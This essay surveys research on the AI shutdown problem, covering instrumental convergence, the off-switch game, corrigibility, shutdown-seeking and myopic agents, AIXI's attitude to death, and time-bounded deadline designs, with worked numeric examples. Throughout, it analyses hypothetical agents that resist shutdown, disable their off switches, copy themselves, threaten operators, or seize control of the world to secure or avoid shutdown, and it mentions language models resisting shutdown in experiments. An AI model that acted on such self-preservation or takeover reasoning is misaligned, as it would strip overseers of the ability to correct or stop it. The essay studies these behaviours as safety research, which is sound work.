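# AI agents that want to be shut down, or whose goals expire

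## Why an agent might resist being switched off

An artificial agent is a system that takes actions to achieve a goal. Agents range from simple chess programs to more capable systems that browse the web, write and run code, or steer a robot. AI safety researchers study how to keep such systems under human control, and the simplest form of control is the ability to turn them off. Since the late 2000s, some of these researchers have argued that a capable agent with almost any goal would have a reason to interfere with that ability, even if nobody had built a survival instinct into it.

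One proposal is to make the agent neutral about shutdown, so that it neither resists nor seeks it. Others make the agent want to be shut down, have its goal expire at a set time, or limit its concern to the near future. All of them respond to the same argument for why an agent might resist being switched off. Explaining that argument requires a few terms.

### Goals, utility and reward

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. For a person who saves money to travel, saving is an instrumental goal. "Wants" need not imply feelings here. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) lets readers who dislike such talk take it as shorthand for the agent acting as if it wants something. For example, MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, acts as if it wants to checkmate its opponent.

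Most arguments about shutdown treat the agent as a maximiser of expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. An even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the agent chooses it over a certain 4. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) gave a reason to expect advanced systems to behave this way. His example was an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles and wastes fuel. He expected a system able to improve itself to remove such faults.

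Engineers often train agents by reinforcement learning. At each step, the environment is in some state, and the agent chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. An episode is one bounded run, such as a single game, after which the environment resets. A reward *k* steps in the future is multiplied by γ<sup>*k*</sup>, where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 10 that is ten steps away is worth about 9 now. With γ at 0.9 it is worth about 3.5, and with γ at 0 it is worth nothing. A low γ therefore gives the agent a short horizon.

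The goal an agent ends up with can differ from the reward used to train it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. He reports that the agent also picked up the goal of collecting keys, and that where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests.

### The argument for self-preservation

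*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gives the example of a robot that plays chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so any action that lets this happen scores very low by the robot's own measure, and the robot will work to prevent it. The same reasoning applies to goals other than chess. Omohundro listed self-protection among several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced systems of any design, and he defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

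*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is first on Bostrom's list. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file their tax returns because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly everything else they want, not because they have a drive to file.

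Bostrom qualified his argument in two ways that matter for later designs. First, he made it for an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". An agent with nothing left to gain after noon has no such reason to be running at one o'clock. Second, he pointed out that software can copy itself and move between machines, so the survival of one particular program may matter little to a software agent. The agent has reason to preserve the pursuit of its goal, which another agent with the same goal could continue.

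The best-known version of the argument comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American, he imagined a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. The robot has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, stresses that this incentive comes from maximising expected utility. The robot would have it even if, other things being equal, it were indifferent to being switched off.

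### The shutdown problem

This matters only for agents that can do something about their off switch. On Thornley's account, MuZero does not know that people could shut it down, and could not stop them if it did. He is concerned with agents that know about the switch and can interfere. They might disable it, make promises or threats, copy themselves to new servers, or block access to their power source.

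Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, posed the design question that such agents raise. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. That covers a good deal, including honesty towards the programmers and the repair of broken safety measures, so they picked out one small piece of it, an agent with a shutdown button, as a model for the rest. Thornley's statement of this shutdown problem has three conditions. The agent must:

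1. shut down when someone presses the shutdown button;
2. not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
3. otherwise pursue its goals competently.

The third condition is needed because a safe agent that does nothing useful solves little. If developers can build agents that shut down on command or agents that do good work, but none that do both, some will choose the agents that do good work. The second condition rules out agents that guard their shutdown button, for obvious reasons, but also agents that press it. An agent that presses its own button at the first chance gets no work done. One that wants the button pressed but cannot reach it is more dangerous, because, as Soares and colleagues point out, it might do deliberate harm to make its programmers press it.

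### A worked example

Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10 points to an agent, and that there is a 20% chance that someone will press its shutdown button before the task is done. The agent can leave the button alone, or it can give up 1 point to make sure either that nobody presses the button or that somebody does. Its choice depends on how much it values being shut down.

Suppose shutdown is worth 0 to an agent. If the agent leaves the off button alone, it has an 80% chance of getting 10, for an expected value of 8. If it prevents the button from being pressed, it is certain to get 10, minus 1 for preventing the press. That leaves 9, which is more than 8, so the agent resists.

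If shutdown is also worth 10, the agent gets 10 whether or not the button is pressed. Interfering with the button, either to prevent shutdown or to cause it, would only lose the agent 1, so it gets on with its task.

Suppose the agent values shutdown at 12. If it leaves the button alone, it can expect 8 from the task and 2.4 from the 20% chance that the button is pressed, for a total of 10.4. If it makes the press certain, it gets 12, which is 1.6 more. It loses 1 by intervening, which is less than it gains, so it presses the button itself.

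| Worth of shutdown to the agent | Leave the button alone | Prevent the press (cost included) | Cause the press (cost included) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 10.4 | 9 | 11 |

These rows correspond to three attitudes. A shutdown-averse agent prefers to keep running and will give something up to prevent shutdown. A shutdown-seeking agent prefers to be shut down and will give something up to cause it. A shutdown-neutral agent will give up nothing to prevent or cause shutdown.

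An agent can have one of the first two attitudes without acting on it. If interfering with the button loses this agent 1 unit of value, it resists only if shutdown is worth less than 5 to it, and presses the button only if shutdown is worth more than 11.25. If shutdown is worth 8, the agent leaves the button alone, but only because interfering would lose it too much. It would still keep the button from being pressed if doing so lost it less than 0.4. It would therefore act on its preference if someone made interference easy enough, or if it were clever enough to find an easier way itself. Strict neutrality requires shutdown and continued operation to be worth exactly the same to the agent.

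Soares and colleagues proved more generally that, for any action that makes a press less likely at some loss to the agent, there is some value of shutdown below which the agent takes that action. Putting the numbers above into their formula gives the same threshold of 5. A mirror-image theorem covers actions that make a press more likely. Thornley's theorems extend the result to a wider class of agents, including some that do not maximise expected utility.

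Discounting also affects whether an agent resists shutdown. Suppose shutdown is again worth 0, but the payoff of 10 arrives ten steps from now and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The task is now worth about 3.5 to the agent, so removing a 20% risk of losing it gains only about 0.7. That is less than what the agent would lose by interfering, so it leaves the button alone.

### Whether the argument predicts dangerous resistance

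The example gives the agent one task and nothing else to care about. Thorstad thinks the general argument depends on that simplification. He splits Bostrom's thesis into the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals and the claim that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue them. He accepts that the first can be true while the second is false. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

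*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that an agent may have several final goals, and respect for human preferences may be one of them. Showing that staying on would serve one goal doesn't show that it would serve the agent's goals as a whole. That conclusion requires specifying what the goals are and how much each one weighs.

Thorstad adds that the argument must show that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. People worry about shutdown because they want to be able to stop an agent in that situation. This is a stronger claim than that agents resist shutdown in general, because the catastrophe would also harm many of the agents' other goals. Thorstad does not expect critics to dispute that some language models have resisted shutdown in experiments,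 but he denies that this does much to support the stronger claim.

A request to shut down also carries information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a robot that wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose it thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the human. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the robot instead announces the plan and waits, and the human knows which case holds, she will allow the good plan and stop the bad one. This raises the expected value to 5, so the robot does better by letting her switch it off. Thorstad uses the same reasoning to argue that an emphatic request to stop should make an agent think it more likely that carrying on would be disastrous. The effect weakens if the agent is already sure of itself or doubts the human's judgement, and it disappears if the agent doesn't care what people want.

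Thorstad is right that the step from "this would help" to "the agent will do it" needs a premise about the agent's other goals. Whether those goals keep the agent from resisting shutdown depends on how much it values them relative to its task. In the worked example, suppose shutdown is worth 0 and the agent counts defying its operators as a loss of 3, on top of the original loss of 1 for preventing the press. Preventing the press still gains 2 but now loses 4, so the agent leaves the button alone. If the task is worth 100 instead of 10, preventing the press gains 20, which outweighs the loss of 4, and the agent's respect for its operators no longer stops it. Thorstad calls the catastrophic form of this "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some achievable goal enough to outweigh the disempowerment of humanity. He thinks nobody has shown that training is likely to produce such agents.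 But nobody has ruled it out, so a designer who cannot tell how much an agent values each of its goals has a reason to want shutdown to be safe without relying on those values.

Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem also drops Thornley's requirement that the agent not cause its own shutdown. He sees nothing obviously wrong with an agent that encourages people to turn it off when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Anyone who wants to build agents that seek shutdown has to relax this requirement at least somewhat.

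### The designs

The proposals differ in how they treat the agent's goals. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's only final goal, with useful work as the means of reaching it. A time-bounded objective counts only what happens before a fixed time, so the agent gains nothing by running past it. A myopic agent cares mainly about the next step or the next few, so it has little to gain from protecting its future. A shutdown-neutral agent keeps its ordinary goals but will not give anything up to make its shutdown more or less likely.

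## The case for making shutdown the goal

An agent presses its own shutdown button if it values shutdown highly enough. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) showed that, in one well-known model of intelligence, making all the rewards negative is enough to cause this, even if nobody has written shutdown into the agent's goal.

The model is AIXI, an idealised reinforcement-learning agent. After each action it receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. Because its environment is initially unknown, it considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and adjusts the weights as percepts arrive. It chooses the actions with the highest expected total discounted reward. No real computer could do this calculation, so AIXI is used for proofs about ideal agents. Martin and colleagues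 warn that the agents people build may behave differently.

### Death as missing probability

Some of the programs that AIXI considers run forever without producing the next percept, and no general method can identify them all in advance. As a result, the probabilities that AIXI assigns to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. For example, if only two percepts are possible and AIXI assigns them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the remaining 0.2 is not assigned to either. Mathematicians call such an incomplete distribution a semimeasure.

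Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.2 as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. In this framework, an agent is a rule that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action. If no percept arrives, the rule lacks the input it needs, and the agent never acts again.

Death in this sense has a value of exactly 0. The agent weights each reward by the probability of the percept that comes with it, and the missing 0.2 of probability contributes no reward. Martin and colleagues proved that the agent, which has no explicit representation of death, behaves exactly as if it had a 20% chance of entering an inescapable state where the reward is 0 at every step.

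If death is worth 0 to an agent, whether the agent seeks it depends on what staying on is worth. Suppose an agent receives +1 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9. Staying on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, so the agent avoids death. Now subtract 2 from every reward, so that the agent receives −1 at every step. Staying on is then worth −10 while death is still worth 0, so the agent takes the first chance to die.

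In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change the agent's best choice in an endless task, because every option loses the same value. Here the subtraction doesn't affect death, since a dead agent receives no rewards. If the designer instead modeled death as a state with its own reward, that reward would fall from 0 to −2 per step. Death would then be worth −20, and the agent would still prefer to stay on.

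| Reward per step while on | Value of staying on | Value of death as missing probability | Value of death as a state whose reward also shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −10 | 0 | −20 |

The theorems behind this are fairly narrow. They cover only a variant of AIXI that knows its environment from the start, and only actions that are certain to kill it immediately. If no reward is negative and the agent has something to gain by living, it never takes such an action. If every reward is negative, it always takes one when it can.

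AIXI has to learn what is dangerous, but it can't observe its own death, so it can learn only from risks that it survives. Suppose it starts out thinking its situation is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 10% chance of death at each step. After surviving ten steps, it puts the probability of the risky case at about 26%, and after fifty steps at about 0.5%. Martin and colleagues proved a general version of this result, in which AIXI becomes more confident that it is safe the more risk it survives, whatever the true risk. An agent that wanted to die would therefore come to doubt unreliable methods as it survived them, which would give it a reason to look for stronger ones.

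Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that reading the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next is just as natural as reading it as death. If so, negative rewards alone may not make an agent seek shutdown. A cautious agent might assign the worst possible value to whatever it is ignorant of. With a reward of −1 at every step, that value is −10, so the missing probability would no longer attract the agent.

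A designer who wants an agent to seek shutdown would do better to give shutdown an explicit value. Martin and colleagues thought such an agent could be useful as a safety device, since it would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. But they also warned that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end itself is a significant design challenge.

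### Work as the price of shutdown

A more basic difficulty is that an agent seeking its own shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful, as *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out. Goldstein and Robinson try to solve this by putting shutdown out of reach and letting the agent earn it.

Their design gives the agent one final goal, which is to be shut down. It also puts the agent in what they call an unfriendly environment, meaning that something in the agent's surroundings or construction stops it from shutting down until it develops a dangerous capability. In the meantime the agent can do useful work, and the operators remove the barrier once it has done enough.

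In one of Goldstein and Robinson's examples, the operators worry that the agent will learn to hack. They put the shutdown button in a safe protected by cryptographic codes and offer the agent access in exchange for completing tasks. An agent that can't hack has to do the tasks to reach the button. If it can crack the codes, Goldstein and Robinson expect it to open the safe and press the button rather than use its new skill against people.

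In another example, a robot is locked in a room whose only door leads to a second room, where a shutdown button is in plain view. The robot stays where its operators want it unless it escapes, in which case it finds the button before anything else.

The agent that receives −1 per step illustrates the bargain. Suppose the operators will open the safe after a job that takes five steps. The agent's total penalty is about 4.1 if it does the job, compared with 10 if it never shuts down. It does the job if cracking the code would take fifty steps, for a penalty of about 9.9, but cracks the code instead if that would take two steps, for a penalty of 1.9. Goldstein and Robinson accept losing the job in such cases, because the operators learn from an early shutdown that the agent has become more capable than they had planned for.

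They call the approach "beneficial goal misalignment". The agent wants to be shut down, which its operators have no interest in for its own sake, and it works for them because they control access to shutdown. Many other attempts to design a safe goal aim for one that matches what people want.

Others have proposed slightly different versions. Eric Zhang (2023), in *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, takes his model from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. His agent's ultimate goal is to cease to exist, and the task its programmers set is secondary. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, suggests that the designer could give the agent a second objective to pursue if it fails to shut down, or could give it only the shutdown goal and promise to shut it down after a reasonable amount of good work.

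The promise of shutdown works only if the agent believes it. People would like to keep running an agent that does its job well, so the agent has some reason to doubt the promise. A second objective avoids this problem by giving the agent a reason to work even if it expects nothing from its operators. But it also gives the agent something to care about besides shutdown, which causes trouble if the agent expects to be running again later.

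Either kind of agent might also spend all its time looking for a way to shut down. Conitzer thinks this could happen with a simple version built on current language models, but he doesn't think the problem is insurmountable. He expects designers could set things up so that, after a short search, the agent's best option is to stop looking and work on its task for a good while.

The bargain also gives operators only partial control. Goldstein and Robinson concede that the agent may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, since without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. They claim only that it will let people turn it off. Operators who wanted to change its goal would have to shut it down first, and the agent would not object to this unless it cared about what happened after the shutdown.

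### Whether shutdown is easy to define

Goldstein and Robinson offer several reasons for choosing shutdown over some other harmless goal. One is that shutdown is easier to define. To train an agent by reinforcement learning, designers must first say what they want and then write a reward that specifies it. Human flourishing is hard to put into words, let alone into a reward. Shutdown is much simpler, and they suggest defining it as the agent's computing use falling below some threshold. They also suggest putting a shutdown button in the training environment and giving the agent a large reward each time it presses the button.

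Even rewards that look simple can go wrong. Goldstein and Robinson describe an agent that was supposed to stack toy bricks. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the bottom of one brick, and it learned to flip the brick over instead of stacking it. But Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers would at least need to define a shutdown goal only once. The same shutdown goal could serve for an AI that makes paperclips and one that manages a business, while a safe way to specify paperclip production would not help with the business.

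A comment defending Zhang's *Mr Meeseeks* proposal adds that people who try to write a shutdown-neutral goal often write a shutdown-seeking one by accident, which suggests that shutdown-seeking goals are easy to specify. This fits the earlier worked example, in which the agent was neutral only at a value of exactly 10 but pressed the button at any value above 11.25. However, specifying a goal is different from giving it to an AI, and Zhang admits that people may not know how to program the wish to cease into an AI as a stable concept.

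The definition is also less simple than it looks. An agent could get its computing use on one machine below a threshold by moving its work to another. A commenter on Goldstein and Robinson's earlier draft asked what it would mean for an agent made of many calls to a language model to shut "itself" down. It might end one call, stop all of them, or erase every copy of the model. Goldstein replied that, for agents that keep a running record of their experience, shutdown could mean adding nothing more to that record. He also expected an agent with human-level general intelligence to have some idea of what counts as itself. The first answer does not account for an agent that goes on acting without updating its record, and the second leaves an important part of the definition to the agent.

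Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge in their published paper how badly this could turn out. An agent might conclude that it ceases to exist whenever it changes or splits in two. At the other extreme, it might regard all its copies, and even similar systems, as itself. It could then try to destroy the world to be sure that none of them remained.

Conitzer asks whether the goal should be to press the shutdown button or to be shut down. An agent that wants only to press the button may find a way to press it without shutting down. An agent that wants only to be shut down may do it in some terrible way, such as blowing up the world. He suggests making the goal to press the button and thereby shut down, which rules out both. This goal still doesn't specify what the agent may do before it presses the button. Conitzer wants it to shut down "gracefully and quickly", without influencing the world much,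 but he notes the usual difficulty of telling an AI precisely what one means. Specifying this would depend in part on separate research into limiting an agent's side effects.

Designers also have the difficult job of specifying which useful work earns a shutdown. If operators measure brick-stacking by the height of the wrong surface, a shutdown-seeking agent will flip the brick and collect its reward, just as the other agent did. But it will then stop, whereas an agent that wants high bricks for their own sake may go on flipping. The shutdown goal therefore makes a badly specified task less harmful.

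### Whether the agent would stop at success

Goldstein and Robinson also claim that a shutdown-seeking agent is unlikely to entrench, by which they mean continuing to spend resources on making a goal more certain after it has been achieved. For example, an agent that wants at least a thousand paperclips might make a million and be 99.999% sure that it has succeeded. If it maximises expected utility, never becomes completely certain of such facts, and cares about nothing else, it still has a reason to become more certain. It may make more paperclips or gather more evidence, and since it doesn't mind using up resources, it eventually competes with people for them.

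Asking an agent for exactly a thousand paperclips would remove its reason to make extras, but the agent could still count and recount the ones it has. If its goal were to shut down instead, it couldn't do anything more about that goal once it had shut down.

An agent can wrongly believe that it has made a thousand paperclips, but Goldstein and Robinson also suggest that it may be impossible for an agent to wrongly believe that it has shut down. They draw on Descartes, who argued that any thinking being can be certain that it exists. If shutdown means ceasing to exist, an agent that is still thinking can be certain that it hasn't shut down. They infer that an agent that wants to shut down should worry less about failing than an agent with another kind of goal.

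The inference is weak. Descartes' argument shows that the agent will never be fooled into thinking that it has stopped. But what it will know after an attempt has little bearing on how far it trusts the attempt beforehand, just as someone about to jump from a plane isn't reassured to learn that he will know at once if the parachute fails. If the agent worries about failure, it will do so before it presses the button, when it can still do something about it.

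Goldstein and Robinson accept that any entrenchment would have to come before a successful attempt at shutdown. They imagine an agent that might want to disempower humanity first because it fears that its attempt will fail and that people will then prevent it from ever trying again. Conitzer raises similar cases. The agent might make major changes to the world so that its plan can't fail or its backup plans have a better chance. It might also release other powerful AI systems to make sure that it shuts down.

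Goldstein and Robinson reply that if the agent tries to disempower humanity, people may stop it and keep it from shutting down, so trying to shut down directly is more reliable. Suppose the button works 95% of the time and the agent gets only one try. If a takeover has a 90% chance of success, and a successful takeover guarantees shutdown, the agent does better to press the button. But if a takeover has a 99% chance of success, the agent does better to attempt the takeover. The reply is therefore less convincing for more capable agents, which people have more reason to fear.

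They add a suggestion from a reviewer that people who notice an attempted takeover could simply let the agent shut down. This would end the immediate danger, but it undermines their first reply. That reply relied on a failed takeover costing the agent its shutdown. If the agent expects people to respond by shutting it down, it gets what it wants whether the takeover succeeds or fails. In the example, its chance of shutdown rises to 100%, against 95% for pressing the button. (Whether it would also make threats for the same reason is a separate question.)

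Impatience is a better safeguard. Suppose shutdown is worth 100 points when it comes, there are no other rewards, and the discount factor is 0.99. Pressing the 95% button now is worth 95. A twenty-step takeover that makes shutdown certain is worth only about 82, so the agent presses the button. But with a discount factor of 0.999, the takeover is worth about 98, so the agent takes over first. If the agent is this patient, the button must almost never fail. Conitzer's design includes an extremely simple, fast and reliable button, and he would tell the agent that using it is the preferred way to shut down.

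Making the button more reliable reduces the gain from preparation but doesn't quite remove it, because an agent that never becomes certain of anything will always think it could do a little more. The argument for the design is that an impatient agent with a good button will lose more by delaying shutdown than it gains by preparing. An agent that wants at least a thousand paperclips loses nothing by delaying shutdown once it has made them.

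### Temporary and permanent shutdown

All this assumes that a working button gives the agent what it wants. That depends on how long the agent wants to stay off. Goldstein and Robinson distinguish between the goals of temporary and permanent shutdown.

An agent that seeks temporary shutdown may want to protect itself while it is off. Before pressing the button, it might set up computer defences to keep people from disabling it permanently. Goldstein and Robinson think this is especially likely if the agent has a secondary goal, such as making paperclips, because it can pursue that goal again only if it is turned back on. The secondary goal that makes the agent useful could therefore restore its reason to preserve itself.

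They suggest that an agent seeking permanent shutdown may have less reason to entrench, because it has no future to protect. A commenter on their draft argued that such an agent might permanently disempower humanity before shutting down, since otherwise there would be some chance of people reviving it. This objection is serious because the agent succeeds only if it stays off, which depends on what people do for the whole of the future. It has to take any precautions against being restarted before it shuts down, and it can always take one more, just as an agent with a million paperclips can always count them again.

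Death in Martin and colleagues' model is also permanent, because the agent never receives another percept. If people restart an agent that was turned off, it receives another percept and the rewards of −1 resume. How bad this is for the agent depends on what it expects after a restart. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people will restart it each time it shuts down, and the discount factor is again 0.9. The agent can press the button now, or first spend some steps making a restart impossible.

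| What the agent expects after a restart | Expected loss if it presses now | Steps it would spend on preventing a restart |
|---|---|---|
| People keep it running for good | 5.0 | up to 6 |
| It does another five-step job, then shuts down | 2.9 | up to 3 |
| It can press the button again after one step | 0.9 | none |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent in the first row would spend up to 68 steps. Operators can therefore reduce the danger by promising the agent that it can shut down soon after every restart. But operators would restart the agent mainly to get useful work from it, and an agent that can press the button straight away does none. The second row is closer to what Goldstein and Robinson have in mind, and there the agent still gains something by making sure nobody can restart it.

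An agent might also want as many shutdowns as it can get. Goldstein and Robinson say that training might produce such an agent by accident, and that it may be particularly likely to entrench. It would have to be on before it could shut down again, so it would gain by controlling the on switch as well as the off switch. They also note that an agent with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with a large part of the population. They say designers would have to avoid these outcomes, but they don't offer a specific way to do so.

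A goal of ending only the current run would avoid most of these problems. An agent with this goal wouldn't care whether people restarted it, or how often, so it would gain nothing by destroying its backups or guarding itself while it was off. It would still have a reason to prepare if it thought its present attempt might fail, so it would need a reliable button and some impatience. Goldstein and Robinson's suggested training doesn't obviously produce this goal rather than the others. If each training run ends when the agent presses the button, an agent that wants only that run to end gets the same reward as one that wants to stay off forever.

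## The case for goals that expire

An agent that wants to stay off cares what people do after it stops. A designer can avoid this by giving the agent an ordinary goal, such as folding laundry, and a time after which nothing counts toward it. After that, the agent doesn't care whether someone turns it back on.

### Three kinds of deadline

People use "deadline" for three arrangements with quite different effects. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for every step it works, and its designer wants it to finish by step 100.

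The designer could give the agent a time-bounded objective, which here counts only the points it earns before step 100. The agent then won't give up any points to keep running past the deadline. But after step 100 every action is worth the same to it, so its goal doesn't determine whether it turns itself off, sits idle or carries on folding.

The designer could instead make being off part of the goal, for instance by deducting 1,000 points if the agent is still on at step 100. This shutdown deadline gives the agent a reason to turn itself off, and it will give up points to make sure it does.

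Or the designer could leave the goal alone and set an external timer that cuts the agent off at step 100. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends a mild form of this to developers, which is to put time limits on the outside functions an agent calls so that a slow one doesn't leave the agent idling for long. An external timer doesn't change the agent's goal, so if the agent would go on earning points after step 100, it still has the usual reason to resist. With a discount factor of 0.99, running forever is worth 100 points to the agent just before the timer goes off, and the points after step 100 are already worth about 37 at the start.

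| Arrangement | What the agent would pay to run past step 100 | What it would pay to be off at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-bounded objective | 0 | 0 |
| Shutdown deadline | 0 | up to 1,000 |
| External timer, goal unchanged | up to 100 | 0 |

A time-bounded objective and an external timer work well together. The agent may not turn itself off, but it has no reason to stop the timer from shutting it down.

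### davidad's shutdown timer

David Dalrymple, an AI researcher who writes online as davidad, worked out a shutdown deadline in detail in response to Russell's argument about the coffee robot. If the robot only has to fetch today's coffee, being shut down tomorrow doesn't interfere with its goal.

Reinforcement-learning theory usually assumes that the reward for an action doesn't depend on the date and that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate forever. davidad cites theorems showing that, under these assumptions, agents that are optimal for randomly chosen rewards tend to avoid shutdown. One justification for the constant rate is that an agent that discounts rewards only by how far away they are, but not at a constant rate, can reverse its plans just because time has passed, and others can exploit this.

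davidad points out that an agent with a clock can escape the constant rate without reversing its plans. Let *R<sub>t</sub>* be the rule that gives the reward at step *t*, and let *h*(*t*) be what happens at that step. From step *t*<sub>0</sub> onwards, the agent's utility is the sum

*U*(*t*<sub>0</sub>, *h*) = *R*<sub>*t*<sub>0</sub></sub>(*h*(*t*<sub>0</sub>)) + *R*<sub>*t*<sub>0</sub>+1</sub>(*h*(*t*<sub>0</sub>+1)) + ...

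The rules can differ from step to step as long as the total stays finite. Someone who plans on Monday to work until Friday and rest on Saturday hasn't changed her mind when she rests on Saturday. Similarly, this agent ranks its remaining options at every step as it did at the start, so it has no reason to rewrite its goal as the deadline approaches.

The proposal applies two reward rules in sequence. For the first *T* steps, the agent earns between *m* and *M* points per step for its task. The second rule then applies for as little as one step, giving the agent 0 if it is off and a penalty of *C* × *T*(*M* − *m*) if it is on, where *C* is greater than 1. The task can change the agent's score by at most *T*(*M* − *m*), so the penalty is *C* times that. In the example, *T* is 100, the rewards run from 0 to 1, and a *C* of 10 gives the penalty of 1,000.

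davidad proves that an optimal agent of this kind shuts down in time with a probability of at least 1 − 1/*C*, provided that some policy, meaning some way of choosing actions, shuts it down in time with certainty. Suppose the optimal agent shuts down in time with probability *p*. It can earn at most *TM* from the task, and it expects to lose (1 − *p*) × *C* × *T*(*M* − *m*) to the penalty. The certain policy never pays the penalty and earns at least *Tm*. An optimal agent can't do worse than that, so

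*TM* − (1 − *p*) × *C* × *T*(*M* − *m*) ≥ *Tm*

which simplifies to 1 − *p* ≤ 1/*C*.

So 1/*C* is the greatest risk of overrunning that the agent would ever accept, and it would accept that much only to turn the worst possible result on its task into the best. This guarantees at least a 90% chance of stopping on time when *C* is 10, and 99.9% when *C* is 1,000. An agent with a good off switch will usually do better than the guarantee, since it loses hardly any work by shutting down just before the deadline. The designer must set *m* low enough to include what the agent earns while it is off. If the agent earns between 5 and 10 per step while working and nothing once it is off, *m* is 0.

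The penalty can end after one step, so the agent has no reason to prevent a restart the following week. This is close to the goal of ending only the current run, except that the agent also does useful work.

### If shutdown is never certain

A commenter objected that no policy shuts an agent down with certainty, because a sensible agent never gives anything a probability of exactly 1. davidad granted that a cosmic ray could always disrupt the hardware and that a sophisticated agent might realize this, but he thought the assumption of certain shutdown was still not terribly inaccurate.

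The theorem extends to cases where shutdown isn't certain. If the best available policy shuts the agent down in time with probability *q*, the same steps show that the optimal agent does so with probability at least *q* − 1/*C*. But the agent now has something to gain by raising *q*. Suppose its off switch fails 1% of the time, for an expected penalty of 10 points. If a second press would probably work, the agent can start one step early and press again if necessary. It loses about 1 point by doing this, but cuts the expected penalty to 0.1. If the 1% is the chance that the switch is broken for good, pressing again is useless, and the agent would give up nearly 10 points of work to find another way to shut down.

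Raising *C* makes this worse. With *C* at 1,000, the penalty is 100,000 points, and a 1% chance of incurring it lowers the agent's expected score by 1,000 points. The task is worth only 100 points, so the agent would abandon it to deal with the switch. A larger *C* strengthens the guarantee only if shutdown is already very reliable.

davidad's reply was to keep *C* from getting too high. He guessed that the remaining incentive would then be too small to justify an expensive precaution such as building another agent to make sure of the shutdown. The commenter answered that an agent that has finished its task with half a day left has nothing better to do, and will pick up whatever scraps of expected utility remain. This seems right for a task with a definite end. An agent paid by the step loses points whenever it stops to take precautions, but a robot that has folded all the laundry can spend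 the afternoon on its off switch for free. A small cost for energy or effort might make those scraps not worth collecting. davidad raised the possibility of having the agent minimise something like energy use once it has reached its maximum score, and said he would think about it more.

### A clock in place of a switch

Arbital's *Shutdown problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a research plan for building a shutdown switch by writing a separate utility function for suspending safely and combining it with the agent's ordinary one. The switch determines which function the agent follows. The agent must also be neutral about whether the switch is used, which is hard to ensure because the agent can influence the people who control the switch.

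davidad lets the time decide instead. Step 100 arrives whatever the agent does, so the agent has nobody to manipulate. It could tamper with its own clock, but it would then run past the real deadline and pay the penalty, which its present goal tells it to avoid. (An agent that is unsure of the time is harder to deal with.)

Existing learning algorithms need only a modest change. Many of them estimate the future reward for each action in each state. davidad adds the time as another input and sets the estimate to zero after the penalty step. The algorithm can then calculate the estimates backwards from that point. Just before the deadline, continuing to work leads to a penalty of 1,000, so the agent shuts down. One step earlier, the agent does better to work for one more step and then shut down. This describes an optimal agent, though, and davidad warns that training might produce one that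 plans past the deadline in unfamiliar situations.

### Before the deadline

Suppose someone tries to shut the agent down permanently before step 100, and the agent can give up 5 points to block the attempt. With 60 steps left, a shutdown would lose it 60 points, so it blocks the attempt. It keeps resisting until only five steps remain, when it would lose 5 points either way. If the attempt has only a 20% chance of going ahead, the expected loss from not blocking is a fifth as large, so the agent stops resisting with 25 steps left.

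The deadline therefore limits how much the agent will give up to avoid shutdown. With 60 steps left, it will never give up more than 60 points, no matter what it could achieve after the deadline. An agent with an infinite horizon has no such limit. davidad worries that even a tiny chance of shutdown threatens everything such an agent could ever achieve, which could make it worthwhile for the agent to take over the world before doing its task.

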